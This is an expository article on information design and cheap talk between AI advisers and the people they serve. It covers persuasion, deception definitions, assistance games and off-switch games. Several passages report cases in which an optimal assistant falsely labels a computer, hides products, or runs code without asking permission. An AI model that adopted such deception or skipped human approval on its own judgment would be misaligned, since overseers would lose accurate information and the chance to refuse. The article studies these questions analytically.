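# Information design and signalling between AI systems: when an adviser's messages help or mislead

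## The sender, the receiver, and what counts as helping or misleading

Information design is the branch of game theory that studies how one agent can influence what another does by choosing what the other learns, without changing anyone's payoffs. Mechanism design, an older field, studies influence through payments, prizes and penalties. Dughmi's *Algorithmic Information Structure Design* treats these as the two basic ways to steer a self-interested agent. Signalling is the broader term for any exchange in which an informed party sends messages and a less informed party acts on them.

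Economists developed the theory for people and firms, but it does not depend on what the agents are made of. An online marketplace sees demand across its whole site, while each seller chooses its own products and prices. The marketplace earns commission on sales, so its income depends on the sellers' decisions, and it can choose what information to show them. Sreenivas and Larson (2026) start from this case in *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* and model both parties as learning programs. Language models are in a similar position to the marketplace when they rank search results or summarise a record that the user cannot see. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Truthful AI Advisors* that such a model may serve a seller who wants a purchase or a platform that wants attention, and these aims differ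 somewhat from the user's. Whether the user, or another program in the user's place, benefits from the model's advice depends on a few features of the situation, which the theory defines precisely.

### The basic model

A sender, or adviser, knows a fact about the world, called the state, that matters to both agents. Only the receiver can act, and it does not know the state. Both agents start from the same prior, a probability for each possible state. The sender's signalling policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing which message to send in each state. After reading the message, the receiver picks an action a. The action and the state s determine the receiver's payoff, u(a, s), and the sender's payoff, v(a, s). In the basic version, messages affect the payoffs only by changing what the receiver does.

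Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, gives the order of events for the case where the sender has the most power. The sender picks a policy, and the receiver sees which one. Nature draws the state from the prior. The policy generates a message, the receiver reads it, and then the receiver acts. Reading the message means applying Bayes' rule, which turns the prior into a posterior:

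P(s | m) = P(m | s) × P(s) / P(m)

Here P(m | s) is the probability that the policy sends message m in state s, and P(m) is the total probability of m across all states. A receiver that reasons correctly takes the action with the highest expected payoff under the posterior.

That formula doesn't include the message's wording. Dughmi recommends thinking of signals as abstract objects because a signal's only meaning to a rational reader comes from how the policy uses it. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained one program to write references and another to hire based on them. In some training runs "1" came to signal a strong candidate, in others "0" did, and the hiring program responded correctly in both cases.

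Three conditions matter most in what follows. The first is how often the sender's and receiver's interests, v and u, favour the same action. The gap between the action the sender wants and the action that is best for the receiver is the sender's bias. The second is commitment, which means that the sender is bound to a known policy before it learns the state. Kamenica's order of events assumes commitment. Without it, the sender can look at the state first and then send whatever message serves its interests, which economists call cheap talk. The third is whether the receiver can check the claims. If a message includes proof of what it claims, the sender can still withhold information but can no longer make things up.

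### The recommendation letter

In the standard example, the sender is a professor and the receiver is a recruiter. Dughmi adapted it from Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, whose original example had a prosecutor and a judge. One student in three is strong and the rest are weak, and only the professor knows which students are strong. The recruiter gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for hiring nobody. The professor gets +1 for any hire and 0 otherwise.

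If the professor writes no letters, the recruiter hires nobody, because hiring a student at random would bring the recruiter 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × (−1) = −1/3 on average. Both then get 0. If the professor reports every student honestly, the recruiter hires the strong third, and both average 1/3 per student. If the professor recommends everyone and the recruiter takes the letters at face value, every student gets a job. The professor then gets 1 per student, and the recruiter averages −1/3, which is worse than the 0 it would get without letters.

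Other policies fall between these extremes, recommending every strong student and a share q of the weak ones. Suppose q = 1/4 and there are twelve students, four strong and eight weak. The four strong students and two of the weak ones get letters. A recruiter who knows this policy gives each recommended student a 4/6 = 2/3 probability of being strong and hires all six. The recruiter gains 4 − 2 = 2 in total, or 1/6 per student, and the professor gets 1/2 per student. For any q, the recruiter gains (1 − 2q)/3 per student by hiring everyone with a letter.

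| Share of weak students recommended | Recruiter knows the policy: professor, recruiter | Recruiter takes letters at face value: professor, recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
| one quarter | 1/2, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/6 |
| three quarters | 0, 0 | 5/6, −1/6 |
| all | 0, 0 | 1, −1/3 |

As long as q is below one half, the two recruiters behave identically. Above one half, the recruiter who knows the policy stops hiring and the letters earn the professor nothing, while the trusting recruiter keeps hiring and starts to lose. (Against a recruiter who knows the policy the professor does best just short of one half, with nearly 2/3 for the professor and next to nothing for the recruiter.)

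### Helping, and why a careful reader cannot lose

Here, a policy helps a receiver if the receiver's expected payoff, given how it actually responds to the messages, is higher than it would be if the receiver took its best action based on the prior alone. If the expected payoff is lower, the policy misleads that receiver. The same policy can therefore help one receiver and mislead another that responds to the messages differently. In the letter example, acting on the prior alone has an expected payoff of 0, so a positive payoff in the table means the policy helps and a negative one means it misleads.

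This is a low standard for helping. A professor who recommends 49 per cent of weak students helps an alert recruiter by 1/150 of a point per student, when full honesty would have helped fifty times as much. But the prior is what the receiver would have had without any adviser, so it is the right comparison for someone deciding whether to listen at all. Full honesty is a better comparison for someone choosing between advisers or deciding what to demand of one.

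A receiver that knows the policy and reasons correctly never does worse on average for having read a message. To see why, let a₀ be the best action on the prior, and write U(a | m) for the expected payoff of action a under the posterior after message m. A receiver that ignores the messages takes a₀ every time and expects

Σ P(m) × U(a₀ | m),

since averaging the posteriors over all messages gives back the prior. A receiver that responds to the messages expects

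Σ P(m) × max U(a | m),

where the maximum runs over all the available actions. Since a₀ is one of those actions, no term of the second sum is smaller than the matching term of the first. The second sum is strictly larger as soon as some message that can occur makes a₀ worse than another action. If no message ever does, as when three quarters of the weak students get letters, the policy is worth exactly nothing to the receiver.

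The result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published a proof in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms traces it back to Leonard Savage in 1954 and to two unpublished pages by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz reduces the argument to the fact that the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

The theorem compares a message with no message. Comparing two policies requires the notion of a garbling. One policy is a garbling of another if someone who has the second policy's messages, and knows nothing else about the state, could produce the first policy's messages by adding noise or merging cases. The q = 1/4 policy is a garbling of honesty because someone with the honest letters could toss two coins for each unfavourable one and replace it with a favourable letter if both land heads. David Blackwell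 proved in 1951 that one policy is at least as good as another for every receiver, whatever the receiver's prior, actions and payoffs, if and only if the second policy is a garbling of the first.

Many pairs of policies have no such ranking. For example, the q = 1/4 professor might have a stricter colleague who recommends three quarters of the strong students and none of the weak. The usual recruiter prefers the stricter policy, getting 1/4 from it and 1/6 from the lenient one. A recruiter who loses only 1/4 of a point on a weak hire prefers the lenient policy, getting 7/24 from it and 6/24 from the stricter one. Neither policy is a garbling of the other, so which is more informative depends on how much the recruiter loses on a weak hire.

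Skyrms lists premises of the theorem that don't concern advisers. Finding out must not change the state or what the actions lead to. His example of a violation is Costello, in an Abbott and Costello film, lighting a match to make sure it is dry. The person must also be certain to update properly on what they learn and then choose the best action. Finally, the proof assumes Savage's form of decision theory, and it fails in evidential decision theory, which ranks an action by how good the news of having chosen it would be.

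Schwarz adds cases where free information hurts a perfectly rational agent. A reader who learns the murderer's name before choosing between a crime novel and a biography loses the pleasure of the novel. In another case, a predictor has put $1 in a black box if she expected you to look out of the window, and $2 in a white box if she did not. You think the two are equally likely. If you don't look, you take the white box and expect $1. If you look, you become confident that she predicted it, so you take the black box, which was worth only 50 cents in expectation before you looked. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that the theorem also does not carry over to agents whose probabilities are ranges instead of single numbers.

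The crime novel and the imprecise probabilities probably matter little for ordinary advice, such as the letters a recruiter reads. The predictor matters more, because other agents do respond to what the receiver is likely to know. For example, a supplier who expects a buyer to have read a market report may quote a different price. The theorem holds for a single decision-maker in a world that does not react to what that decision-maker reads.

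### What has to go wrong

Within those limits, a receiver that loses on average from listening must have made some mistake, and there are not many to choose from.

The receiver may be wrong about the adviser's policy. A recruiter who believes that a quarter of weak students get letters, when three quarters do, hires on every letter and gets an average payoff of −1/6. Often the mistake starts with the adviser's bias, because few receivers see a policy written down and most infer it from what they think the adviser wants. A recruiter who wrongly believes that the professor is paid only for good hires should expect honest letters, but even correct calculations based on that belief will be useless.

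A receiver may also be naive and ignore what the sender wants. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such a receiver as one that treats any stated fact as true with probability 1 − ε, for some small ε, regardless of who states it or what they stand to gain.

A receiver can also reason badly from correct premises. Suppose weak students are twice as common as strong ones, and the recruiter knows that all strong students and 60 per cent of weak ones get letters. The probability that a student with a letter is strong is 1/(1 + 1.2), about 45 per cent, so the recruiter should not hire. A recruiter who forgets that weak students are twice as common gets 1/(1 + 0.6), about 63 per cent, hires, and loses an average of 1/15 of a point per student. Skyrms gives a purer example, the compulsive loser,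 who updates perfectly and then picks the worst available action.

None of these mistakes guarantees a loss. The trusting recruiter facing the q = 1/4 professor is certain that every recommended student is strong. A third of them are not, but this recruiter still earns exactly what the well-informed recruiter earns. Too much suspicion usually does little harm as well. A recruiter who ignores honest letters earns 0 instead of 1/3, which is no worse than having no professor.

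### Lying, withholding, garbling and misleading

Everyday words for bad advice mix up facts about the speaker, the sentence and the listener. It helps to pull them apart.

A sender lies when it sends a message whose ordinary meaning it believes to be false. This requires a shared language. If "0" and "1" mean only what the policy makes them mean, a sender cannot lie, though it can still be uninformative. A sender withholds when it leaves out something it knows that would change what the receiver does. Abdulhai and colleagues represent both by breaking the world into a list of yes-or-no facts. Each message marks every fact with yes, no, or a dash for omission. A lie is an entry the sender knows to be wrong, and withholding is a dash. An adviser with exactly the receiver's goals may also have reason to omit some facts, so withholding alone is not evidence of conflicting goals.

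Garbling is a property of the whole policy, and it can occur with either of the other two. Suppose a second professor never lies, and writes "this student attended my course" for all the strong students and a quarter of the weak, and "this student is weak" for the rest. The first professor, with the same q, wrote "this student is strong" where the second writes "this student attended my course". The first lies to the recruiter about two students in twelve, while the second only withholds information. A recruiter who knows both policies still draws the same posteriors from them and earns the same 1/6, so the lie makes a difference only to a reader who takes the letters literally.

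Attempts to define such categories in logic run into the same overlap. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews definitions that compare the speaker's payoffs. It finds that a definition meant for withholding fits half-truths better, and that one meant for lying may also cover bullshit, which is talk without regard for truth. It also notes that these definitions leave out deception, which needs a listener, because they cover only the speaker.

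Misleading, in the payoff sense given above, is about what happens to the listener. It comes apart from lying in both directions.

A true statement can mislead. Suppose all strong students and three quarters of the weak ones attended every lecture, and the professor's letters mention perfect attendance whenever it is true and are otherwise blank. The letters contain nothing false, so the professor would get a perfect score on a measure that counts false sentences. But a recruiter who takes the remark as praise and hires every student who receives it gets −1/6 per student, as in the third row of the table. A recruiter who knows how common perfect attendance is hires nobody and loses nothing.

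A false number, by contrast, can be harmless. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave language models a true value between 0 and 1 and a payoff that was highest when the receiver's action was a fixed amount b above that value. The receiver's loss was the square of the difference between its action and the true value. The models mostly announced the true value plus b. With b at 0.01, 99.5 per cent of the numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. A receiver that knows b can subtract it to recover the true value, so the sender gains nothing by exaggerating.

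A receiver may not know b. If all true values are equally likely, a receiver without advice chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12 on average, about 0.083. With b at 0.12, a receiver that takes the announced number at face value loses at most 0.0144. Even a receiver that believes a consistent exaggerator therefore does much better than one without advice, and the bias would have to reach about a third of the whole scale before the advice did harm. The receiver still does worse than it would with an honest adviser. *Mislead* seems too strong a word for this, although every number the receiver saw was false.

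A policy that helps on average can also end badly in a particular case. Under the q = 1/4 policy, one student in six is weak and recommended, and the recruiter who hires that student loses a point. The policy still leaves the recruiter 1/6 of a point better off on average, and a recruiter who refused to risk such a loss would have to give up the strong students too. Lin and colleagues analyse the same family of policies and put the professor's "lie" in quotation marks, because the recruiter still gains from following the letters as long as q is below one half. The theorem does not guarantee that any single message will help, so one bad outcome is weak evidence against an adviser. A record of two hundred outcomes would be much stronger evidence of whether the adviser helps or misleads.

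### Deception as intent and false belief

On this account, a professor can lie to the recruiter about one student in six and still count as helpful. Many people will feel that the account should also consider intent. Abdulhai and colleagues review the philosophical debate about what counts as deception. The traditional definition of deceiving, "to cause to believe what is false", also covers people who spread an honest mistake, so many philosophers require that the deceiver intend to deceive. Others would include keeping someone in a false belief by saying nothing.

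Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned the intentional version into a test on behaviour in 2023, using structural causal games. These are diagrams of a game in which the nodes are chance events, decisions and payoffs, and the arrows mark what influences what and who observes what. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate the definition. A sender deceives a target about a proposition if three things hold:

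1. the sender intentionally causes the target's decision;
2. the target believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. the sender does not believe it.

We need definitions of belief and intention that work for a program whose thoughts nobody can read. An agent believes a proposition if it acts as it would after observing that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently after observing that the proposition was false. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it chose its policy over an alternative to bring about that outcome. If the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be content with the alternative.

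The example is a small war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and chooses to defend or retreat. An attacker sees this choice and wants to attack only a weak defender. A weak defender would rather retreat than defend, but it cares more about avoiding an attack, so in equilibrium the defender always defends and the attacker never attacks a defender who does. When the defender is weak, this is deception because all three conditions hold. The attacker acts as though the defender were strong, the defender knows it is not, and the defender chose to defend in order to prevent the attack.

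The deceptive signal doesn't change the attacker's expected payoff. The attacker gets 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one, and with or without the signal it holds back and is right nine times in ten. An honest defender would have enabled it to be right every time. The attacker also need not have been fooled in the ordinary sense, since it may know the defender's policy and put the chance of weakness at exactly one in ten. It has a "false belief" only because the definition infers belief from a yes-or-no action.

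A second example from Sahbane and colleagues shows the disagreement more strongly. The target bets on which of three values a hidden number has. The sender sees the number and usually gains when the bet is right. One time in ten, it gains more if the target bets on the next value along, so it reports the wrong number. This policy is deceptive under the causal definition, yet the target's best response is to follow every report, because it then bets correctly nine times in ten, compared with one in three without the sender. This case resembles the professor example with q = 1/4, but the listener's odds are better.

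The disagreement also runs the other way. A professor might sincerely think that all of their students are strong. The basic model excludes this case because it assumes the sender knows the state, but advisers like this are common enough. The professor recommends everyone, a trusting recruiter hires everyone, and the payoffs are 1 and −1/3, the same as with the cynical professor in the third benchmark. The recruiter was misled under the payoff standard but not deceived, because the professor believed everything in the letters.

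Payoffs seem the right measure of whether a receiver should listen, since the sincere professor harms the recruiter as much as the cynical one. Intent matters for predicting what the adviser will do when circumstances change. The sincere professor would improve if shown the students' later careers, while the cynical one would learn which recruiters check the recommendations.

The choice of definition matters in practice when someone trains an agent against it. Sahbane and colleagues tried two ways of preventing deception in their games. The first cut the link between the sender's message and the target's decision during training, so that the sender could not learn to exploit it. This produced an honest defender in the war game. It failed in the betting game, where the sender could earn only by influencing the bet and so had no reason to send informative reports. The second tested each candidate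 policy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones. It found the best honest policy in both games by checking every possible situation, which is feasible when there are only a handful.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses an intermediate measure of deception, the victim's regret. This is the gap between what the victim expects to earn acting on its false beliefs and what it would expect to earn if it could see through the bluff. Regret measures payoffs, but against a stricter baseline than acting on the prior. The credulous reader of exaggerated numbers has a regret of up to 0.0144, even though listening helped. The trusting recruiter under the q = 1/4 policy has none, because seeing through the professor would not have changed any hires.

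Abdulhai and colleagues also focus on beliefs, and they compared several measures of deception with human judgement. Twenty people rated how deceptive sixty dialogues between language models were, including dialogue in which a seller talked a buyer into a house viewing. The number of false statements correlated with the ratings at 0.61, while how far the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth correlated at 0.79. The correlation was still 0.74 for how far the beliefs moved in any direction, which suggests that sixty dialogues are too few to distinguish finely between the belief measures. But the raters do seem to have judged deception more by what the listener ended up believing than by the number of false statements. The listener was always a model that had not been told to be suspicious, so the ratings apply to the trusting recruiter and leave open how well the same sales talk would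 work on a buyer who knew what the seller wanted.

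## Advisers who share the receiver's goal

If the professor in the letter example earned whatever the recruiter earns, the professor would write honest letters, because those earn the recruiter the most. More generally, when a sender and receiver have the same payoff, they get the highest payoff possible in every state if the sender reports the state and the receiver takes the best action for it. Neither then has a reason to change its policy.

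When an adviser shares the receiver's goal, telling everything is never worse than telling less, even if the receiver also has private information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, prove that a larger set of free messages never lowers the best payoff the two can reach together, because they can still use any pair of policies that works with fewer messages. Full revelation is not always the only optimum, though. A professor who writes only "hire" or "don't hire" does as well as one who sends complete transcripts.

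The argument requires more than a common payoff. Sending messages must not reduce that payoff, and there must be enough different messages to describe everything the adviser knows. The receiver must understand the messages and then choose well, and nobody else must react to what the receiver has learned. If any of these conditions fails, an adviser with exactly the same goal as the receiver may still do better by saying less, and occasionally by showing something false.

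### Assistance games without a channel

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant get the same payoff, but only the person knows what it rewards. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the version in which the person and the assistant each see only part of the world. Both can act, possibly many times, and the assistant's actions can change what the person sees. The game need not include a way to send messages.

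An assistant's action interferes with a person's observations if another available action would have had the same effects on the world and the immediate payoff, and what she sees is a garbling of what that other action would have shown her. Requiring the same effects excludes cases where the assistant blocks her view only because the useful action happens to block it.

If an assistant has no information that the person lacks, and she responds optimally, it never needs to interfere. In one example, the assistant installs software on a machine where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. The person can then run an experiment that scores +1 if the software is installed and −2 if it is not. Without a log, the experiment would average −1/2, so she declines and both get 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a successful installation, and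 the average is 1/2. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas training on ratings from someone who sees only part of the work can reward hiding them.

Private information changes this. A user asks an assistant for a list of installable versions of CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Of the ten versions, some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. She can see from the list which are available, while the assistant can see which are compatible. The assistant can communicate only by removing entries from the list. Choosing a version that is both available and compatible scores 1, and any other outcome scores 0.

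Suppose five versions are available and two are compatible. With the full list, the user has to guess and gets an average payoff of 2/5. If the assistant removes every incompatible version, both remaining versions work and she gets 1. All optimal pairs of policies in this game involve removing entries. The user doesn't need to know about the removal and can choose as if the list were complete.

This does not contradict the theorem that free information never hurts, because neither list is a garbling of the other for a user who knows why entries are left out. From the short list she learns which versions are both available and compatible, which she could not have learned from the full list. In exchange, she loses the names of versions that are available but useless. The same was true of the lenient professor's letters and the strict colleague's, neither of which were a garbling of the other.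 For a user who has no idea why entries disappear, the short list is a garbling of the full one.

Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair in which the assistant's policy, taken as a whole, does not interfere. If another policy would have the same effects as the assistant's policy in an optimal pair and show the person more, the assistant can switch to it without changing the payoff, because the person can add the noise or merge the cases herself and then act as she did before. So the value of information carries over to two agents with a common payoff, if one compares whole policies and the person responds optimally to the one in use.

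### False labels and short summaries

Sometimes the person has information the assistant lacks. A user picks one of two computers on a shared cluster, and later the assistant will pick one for her. She cares a lot whether a computer is built for graphics chips (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little whether the CPU comes from Intel or AMD. The assistant knows neither preference. Today both computers are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD. Getting her favourite today is worth 1, and getting the right type later is worth 10.

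If the assistant describes the computers accurately, her choice reveals only which brand she likes. With all preferences equally likely, she gets 1 today and an average of 5 later, because the assistant then has to guess. If the assistant relabels one of the two as a GPU machine, her choice reveals the preference that matters for the later decision. She gets her favourite brand today only half the time, but the later choice is always right, and her average total rises from 6 to 10.5.

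The assistant knows the label is false, but the trick doesn't depend on fooling the user. In the game, the two computers sometimes really are of different types, so a user who knew about the relabelling would still do best to choose by the label. Emmons and colleagues prefer the word "interference" to "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities, though vaguer ones.

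The pair could also earn 10.5 without false labels. She could pick the first computer if she likes GPUs and the second if she likes CPUs, whatever their brands. They would have to agree on this in advance, and she would have to ignore what she wants today. Emmons and colleagues find this implausible for a real user, and they show that if she picks what she likes best now, every optimal assistant in this game interferes.

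Their remaining reason for interference applies even without private information, as long as the person makes mistakes. She must choose between two flags (settings) for a terminal command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which shows only which flag is better. She picks each flag with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff), so she makes fewer mistakes when β is larger or when the flags' expected payoffs differ more.

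With β = 1 and the full page, she picks the better flag 99.9 per cent of the time when it is worth 7, but only 73 per cent of the time when it is worth 1. Her average payoff is 3.862. The summary hides which of these values applies, so she always expects 4 from the better flag and 0 from the other. She then picks correctly 98 per cent of the time, and her average payoff rises to 3.928.

The effect is small and depends on β. At β = 0.1, where she chooses almost at random, the full page gives 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because only large stakes influence her choices much. Emmons and colleagues motivate the example by saying that a long manual is easy to misread, but nothing in their model makes long text harder to read. They leave to later work the experiments with people that would test whether people become careless in the way the formula assumes.

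Their own experiment simulates how much an assistant should hide. A shopper chooses among five products, each worth the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. She sees one number for every product, and the assistant sees the other number for some of them. The assistant can hide products but can't speak. When it knew none of its numbers, each additional hidden product lowered the payoff. The more numbers it knew, the more hiding helped. When it knew two numbers and the shopper chose almost at random, hiding four of the five products was best, which amounts to choosing for her. For more accurate shoppers, hiding four was too many, because hiding a product also removes a number that only the shopper could use.

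The trade-off is easy to compute for a shopper who never errs and an assistant that knows all five of its numbers. The average payoff is 1.333 with nothing hidden, 1.383 with one product hidden, 1.417 with two or three, and 1.333 again with four. If the assistant could tell the shopper its numbers, the average would be 1.477. Hiding two or three products provides a little more than half of the gain that sharing the numbers would.

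### Asking permission as a message

An assistant also reveals information when it asks before acting in some situations but not in others. In the original off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, an assistant can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or refuse. If the person is rational and knows everything the assistant knows, waiting is never worse than the other two options. Garber and colleagues gave each side private information and found that the best assistant sometimes acts without asking.

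In their File Deletion Game, a person wants to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has a piece of code for the job, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code pays 0, and running it pays the following:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
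|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person can base her decision only on her version number. On 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On 2.0 it is worth +2 on average, so she approves. The pair earns an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

Those answers are right for modern code but wrong for legacy code, where she turns down the +3 and accepts the −1. So the best assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Together they earn (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, more than with any other pair of policies. If the assistant could send one word telling her which kind of code it had, she would make every decision herself and approve only the two good cases. The payoff would then be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, a quarter point higher.

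It would be natural to expect an assistant to ask more often as the person learns more. Garber and colleagues show that the opposite can happen. In a variant of the game there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

A person who can see only the first digit refuses on 1.x and approves on 2.0. The best assistant always asks, and the pair's payoff is 1. If she can see the full number, she also approves on 1.1, because the average payoff there is positive. That is right for type B but wrong for type A, where she would reject the +1 and let the −2 through. Asking about type A yields a total of −2 + 3 = 1 across the three versions, while running it without asking yields 1 − 2 + 3 = 2. The best assistant therefore stops asking about type A, and the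 pair's payoff rises to 4/3. Making the assistant less informed can also lead it to ask less. For example, a bug-fixing assistant that can no longer tell "some bugs" from "many bugs" stops asking about "some".

Adding messages can also reduce asking if there are still too few. In the next game, the assistant sees the column, the person sees the row, and all twelve cells are equally likely.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
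|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 15 | −30 | −3 |
| B2 | −30 | 15 | −3 |
| B3 | −30 | −30 | 4.5 |
| B4 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Without messages, the best assistant always asks, the person approves only in B4, and the pair earns 90/12 = 7.5. With two messages, the assistant can ask in A1 and A2, saying which it is, and act alone in A3. This earns 9.875, while always asking earns at most 9.75 because two of the three columns have to share a message. With three messages, always asking is best again and earns 10.375. Garber and colleagues' table corresponds to 3 where this one has 4.5. With 3, the two policies tie at 9.75, so their printed example doesn't prove the claim without this small change. Making A1 and A2 rare and raising the stakes there can produce cases where one additional message switches the best assistant from always asking to almost never asking.

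These games are built to make a point, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often anything like them occurs in practice. But the games do show that an assistant asking more often isn't a reliable sign that the person has better information.

### Costly warnings and a shared code

Sending a message in those games does not lower the payoff, and both sides know what each message means. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, drops both assumptions. A warehouse robot proposes a fast grab from a high shelf, and its sensors can tell whether the shelf bracket is sound. The grab is worth +430 on average if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. The operator cannot see the bracket and puts the chance that it is failing at 0.30. She expects 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49, so on her own she lets the robot proceed. Asking her to check lowers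 the pair's payoff by 100.

Suppose the robot sees a failing bracket. If the operator treats requests as routine, she will approve this one too, so asking would only waste 100. The robot therefore says nothing and topples the stack, even though it wants exactly what she wants. If both understand that the robot asks only when the bracket is failing, she stops it as soon as it asks. The two cases have the same payoffs, sensors and available message, and differ only in how she interprets the message.

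The robot is not certain that the operator minds this kind of accident, since some operators might value the grab even then. Even if the operator would understand a request perfectly, the robot should send one only if the probability that she minds, times 840, exceeds the 100 lost by asking. In Tong's example that probability is 0.5, so the robot should ask. Below about 0.12, silence is the best joint policy.

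An operator who treats requests as routine can learn from experience, but she learns from an accident. A failing bracket leads to a toppled stack or a dropped item nine times in ten, and a sound one never does.

It would be better for both sides to have the code beforehand. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) shows that optimal play in assistance games requires the person to choose actions partly to inform the robot, and the robot to interpret them that way. Critics object that such a robot may misinterpret a person who had no such intention. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives algorithms that let both sides arrive at a code through repetition and come close to the best joint policy. The person changes her behaviour rarely and the assistant adapts quickly, so the assistant can adjust before her behaviour changes again.

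### Outsiders who react

Advice can also hurt when a third party knows that the receiver has an adviser. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a defender, an attacker and an AI adviser that shares the defender's goal. The defender can guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Whatever the attacker does, a correct guess earns her one point more than declining, and a wrong guess leaves her with −10. Without advice she declines, and the attacker's best reply leaves her with 3. With private advice she guesses correctly, but the attacker expects this and switches to the move that works against a correct guess, which leaves her with 2.

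The defender would be better off if the adviser could credibly promise to keep quiet. But once the adviser has seen the fact, speaking always gains her a point, so the attacker would not believe the promise. A public adviser that can prove what it says may do far more damage. In a second example, it announces the defender's strength whenever she is strong, so the attacker can infer from silence that she is weak, and her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5.

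When the attacker hears everything that the defender hears, an adviser who shares the defender's goal may need to withhold some information. Mattsson and colleagues describe a contest with four equally likely states. In two of them the defender wins if she knows the state, and in the other two the attacker wins if he knows it. If the adviser announces every state, each side wins half the time, as they would with no advice. If the adviser announces only the two states that the defender can use, she wins three quarters of the time.

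### What a better channel fixes

Most of these problems disappear if the two agents can tell each other what they know. Emmons and colleagues prove that when the assistant can send the person everything it sees, some optimal pair of policies involves no interfering actions, and the person can take what she sees at face value. The CUDA assistant can just name the compatible versions. The cluster example needs a channel from the user to the assistant, since the missing fact is the user's own preference. With channels both ways, she can state it and choose the computer she likes. In the off-switch games, an assistant that can pass on all of its observations can always ask the person without lowering the payoff, no matter how much she knows.

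Emmons and colleagues don't regard this as a complete answer, because real messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. A user may also not want to answer a question before each of a hundred small decisions. These are good reasons to expect some filtering from any useful assistant, but much weaker reasons for false labels. Asking one question about GPUs would probably do less harm than the loss of trust if the user discovered a false label, which the model doesn't include.

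Even with a good channel, the assistant may not ask. If the person can tell the assistant everything she knows, never asking is also optimal, and the common payoff is the same either way. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff in such a model may leave out things the person cares about. Someone who wants the off switch as protection against that has to require it separately.

Other results hold even with a perfect channel. At β = 1, the error-prone user still does better with the summary, because she already understands the manual page and her errors come from how she chooses. In a similar case from Garber and colleagues, the person ignores what the assistant's request reveals. She earns 1/3 with a precise view of her situation and 1/2 with a coarser one. With the precise view, she refuses in a situation that is bad on average, although the assistant would have asked only when it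 was good. Tong's robot still stays silent when the drawbacks of a warning outweigh its likely benefit. The attacker who anticipates good advice still does damage, even though that advice is private, free and perfectly understood.

Shared goals therefore don't guarantee transparency, and missing information is weak evidence of conflicting goals. An assistant that hides three of five products may know they are bad, or it may work for the seller of the other two, and the shopper sees the same list either way. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants disclose when they filter and let the user undo it. For the CUDA list, one line saying the incompatible versions are missing would be enough. But an assistant with a different aim could write the same line, so the user would need some reason to believe it.

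## Cheap talk: messages without cost, proof or commitment

When an assistant tells a user that a list leaves out incompatible versions, the user has only the assistant's word for it. This message is cheap talk, because the assistant can send it without proof and just as easily whether or not it is true. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from costly signals and from persuasion, where the sender commits to a policy in advance. All three also appear in research on groups of learning agents, usually without these names.

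Cheap talk also includes non-binding announcements of what an agent plans to do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small language models playing games like the Prisoner's Dilemma switched between actions much less often when they exchanged such announcements. This section instead covers messages about a fact that only the sender knows.

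### Equilibrium and babbling

When the sender can't commit to a policy, the receiver has to work out which messages the sender would want to send, and that depends on how the receiver will respond. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither agent could gain by changing only its own. In every state, the sender's message must serve it at least as well as any other message would, given the receiver's responses. After every message, the receiver's action must be the best one under the posterior that the sender's policy implies.

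Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which the sender's messages have nothing to do with the state and the receiver ignores them. The sender has no reason to prefer one message to another when the receiver ignores them all, and the receiver has no reason to listen to uninformative messages.

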